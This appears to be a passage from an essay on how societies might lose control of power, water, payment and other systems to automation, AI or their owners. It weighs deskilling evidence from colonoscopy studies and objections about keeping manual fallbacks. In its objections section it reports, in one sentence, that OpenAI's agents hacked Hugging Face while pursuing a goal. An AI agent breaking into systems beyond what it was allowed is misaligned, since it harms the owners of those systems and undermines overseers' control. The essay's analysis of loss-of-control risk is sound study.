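Bainbridge based this on earlier studies and her knowledge of industry, not an experiment of her own. A later experiment supported only part of it. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying was mostly still good, even though many said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument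 had failed. If the same is true of water and power, an operator may remember how to start a pump but not how to work out which one to start.

The first evidence that AI in medicine might weaken doctors' skills came from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

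The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

Using the AI seems to make losing it more harmful. Randomised trials had found that this kind of AI raises doctors' adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average while it is on. But if the Polish result is right, patients at a clinic that loses its AI are worse off for a time than if the clinic had never used it.

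The fall may have had another cause, since the researchers didn't assign clinics or doctors to use AI at random. The second group of patients was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that colonoscopies at the clinics rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors might instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark something, and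 they could presumably break that habit much faster than relearn a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial supports that idea to some extent. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

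| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the AI's help. Neither group did significantly worse without it than they had before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' lapse may have been temporary, because when the researchers tested those doctors, they were still using AI on other days.

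The trial is too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed, and because they were still learning, their improvement could hide a loss. There is little evidence beyond these two studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

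Neither study tested the effect of long disuse, which matters most for a power grid or a water plant. The Polish doctors still worked without AI on many days, while a control-room operator might go years without running anything by hand. All the doctors in both studies had also learned to do colonoscopies without AI, so we can't tell from them how doctors who learn with AI from the start would do. I think Bainbridge is probably right that skills fade with long disuse, but the AI studies so far provide little evidence of how fast this happens.

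### Objections

Perhaps the most natural objection is that rich societies have depended on electricity for about a century and haven't lost control of it. Switching off a national grid for a month would kill people, but people have kept changing the grid a piece at a time. Britain got about 40 percent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in September 2024 without losing its electricity supply.

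This is good evidence that people don't lose control of a system just because it is very hard to withdraw. It is less reassuring about systems that people can't break down into parts they understand. Engineers knew what a coal station did for the grid, so they could work out how to replace it. If a single trained model scheduled every power station in a country, and nobody knew how it produced its schedules, engineers would find it harder to replace one part at a time. They could still test an alternative model alongside it.

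Ordinary controllers also have no aims of their own. A controller that starts a pump when a tank is low will never resist an engineer who wants to replace it. This is a strong reason to doubt the fifth step for most of the automation in water and power today.

But a system can serve the wrong ends without wanting anything. Christiano's crime figures could mislead a city for years even if the software had no goal of staying in use, because officials who relied on the figures would defend the software. Some newer AI systems also choose their own steps towards a goal, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. So far, banks give such agents little freedom over payments, and this objection would weaken if banks gave them more.

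A related reply is that machines depend on people more than people depend on them. Workers have to run the power stations, replace broken parts and keep the data centres cool, and if they stopped, the AI would stop too.

People could certainly unplug the machines, but Kaczynski's argument depends on what happens to everyone else afterwards. An engineer who cuts the power to a data centre to stop a harmful system also cuts off every hospital and bank that relies on that data centre. In the longer term, though, losing control permanently is much harder as long as people do the repairs, because some of them will know how the equipment works. Robots that could maintain power stations on their own would remove much of that protection.

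Competition may also protect people by giving them a choice of systems. When companies withdrew AI models in 2025 and 2026, most customers could switch to another one. But rivals can only take over if they have spare capacity. Suppose three suppliers each serve a third of the country's banks and can each handle 20 percent more work than usual. If one has to shut down, the other two can take on only 40 percent of its work. To take on all of it, they would each need 50 percent spare capacity, and few companies pay for that much idle equipment.

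Competing AI suppliers may also share a flaw, for example because they trained their models in similar ways. Switching suppliers doesn't restore the ability to do without AI, but it does let people reject a bad system. That may be all the control they need, provided at least one available system is good.

The last objection is that people can keep their fallbacks. Crews in Ukraine restored power by hand in 2015 because they still had the equipment and knew how to use it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run a process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that would be impractical. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, but simulators can teach people how to approach an unfamiliar problem.

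I find this objection the most persuasive because it shows that the second step is a choice. But someone has to pay for the fallback, and companies that pay may lose business to those that don't. In Sweden, each shop that gives up cash makes cash more expensive for the rest. Keeping a fallback may therefore require a law, as it did in Sweden, and lawmakers have to act early. Grey and Segerie describe the difficulty of doing so as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change how they use it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is expensive.

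Manual fallbacks are also limited by human reaction time. No amount of practice would let a person act as fast as a protective relay. Bainbridge concluded that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Losing control to a machine, a company or a state

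Suppose the company that runs a country's only payment app doubles the fees it charges shops. The shops can't refuse, because their customers no longer carry cash. The app is working as the company intends, so the shops have lost control to the company rather than to the app. Kaczynski allowed for this too, in the same passage that Joy quoted. He thought that if people did keep control of the machines, a tiny elite would control the large systems and everybody else would be at its mercy.

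One way to tell the cases apart is to ask who could change what the system does without unacceptable harm to themselves. If the company's directors could lower the fees tomorrow, they have effective control and their customers don't. If the directors wanted to change the system but couldn't, because their engineers no longer understood it and the company would collapse without it, nobody has effective control.

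There are already examples of control passing to a company. Ukraine's army relies heavily on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2023 Musk confirmed that he had refused an emergency request to activate the service as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because he thought Ukraine would use it to attack the Russian fleet there. Whether or not he was right, a private citizen made a decision that an army would normally make for itself. Control can also pass to a state. In June 2026, foreign customers of the AI model Fable 5 lost access within hours because of an order from the US government.

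Sienicki and Sienicki warn that concentrating AI in a few organisations could give them too much power, but that spreading it widely could make it harder to monitor. Neither arrangement is safe without some way for people to challenge and correct decisions.

The remedy depends on whether the danger comes from the machine or its owner. If the machine has the wrong goal, engineers can test it, limit what it can do and keep a simpler system ready. Testing and limits do little against an owner who is happy with what the machine does. People then need courts, competition law, elections or a supplier in another country. A simpler backup helps in both cases, because shops that can still take cash can more easily refuse a higher fee and survive a software fault.

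Companies also have a reason to blur the distinction between being unable to switch off a harmful system and being unwilling to. A company that says it can't safely switch one off may be thinking mainly of its own lost income. Regulators could check by asking for separate estimates of what switching the system off would cost the company and its customers. If the customers could manage without it for 30 days at little cost, the company still has effective control and has decided not to use that control.
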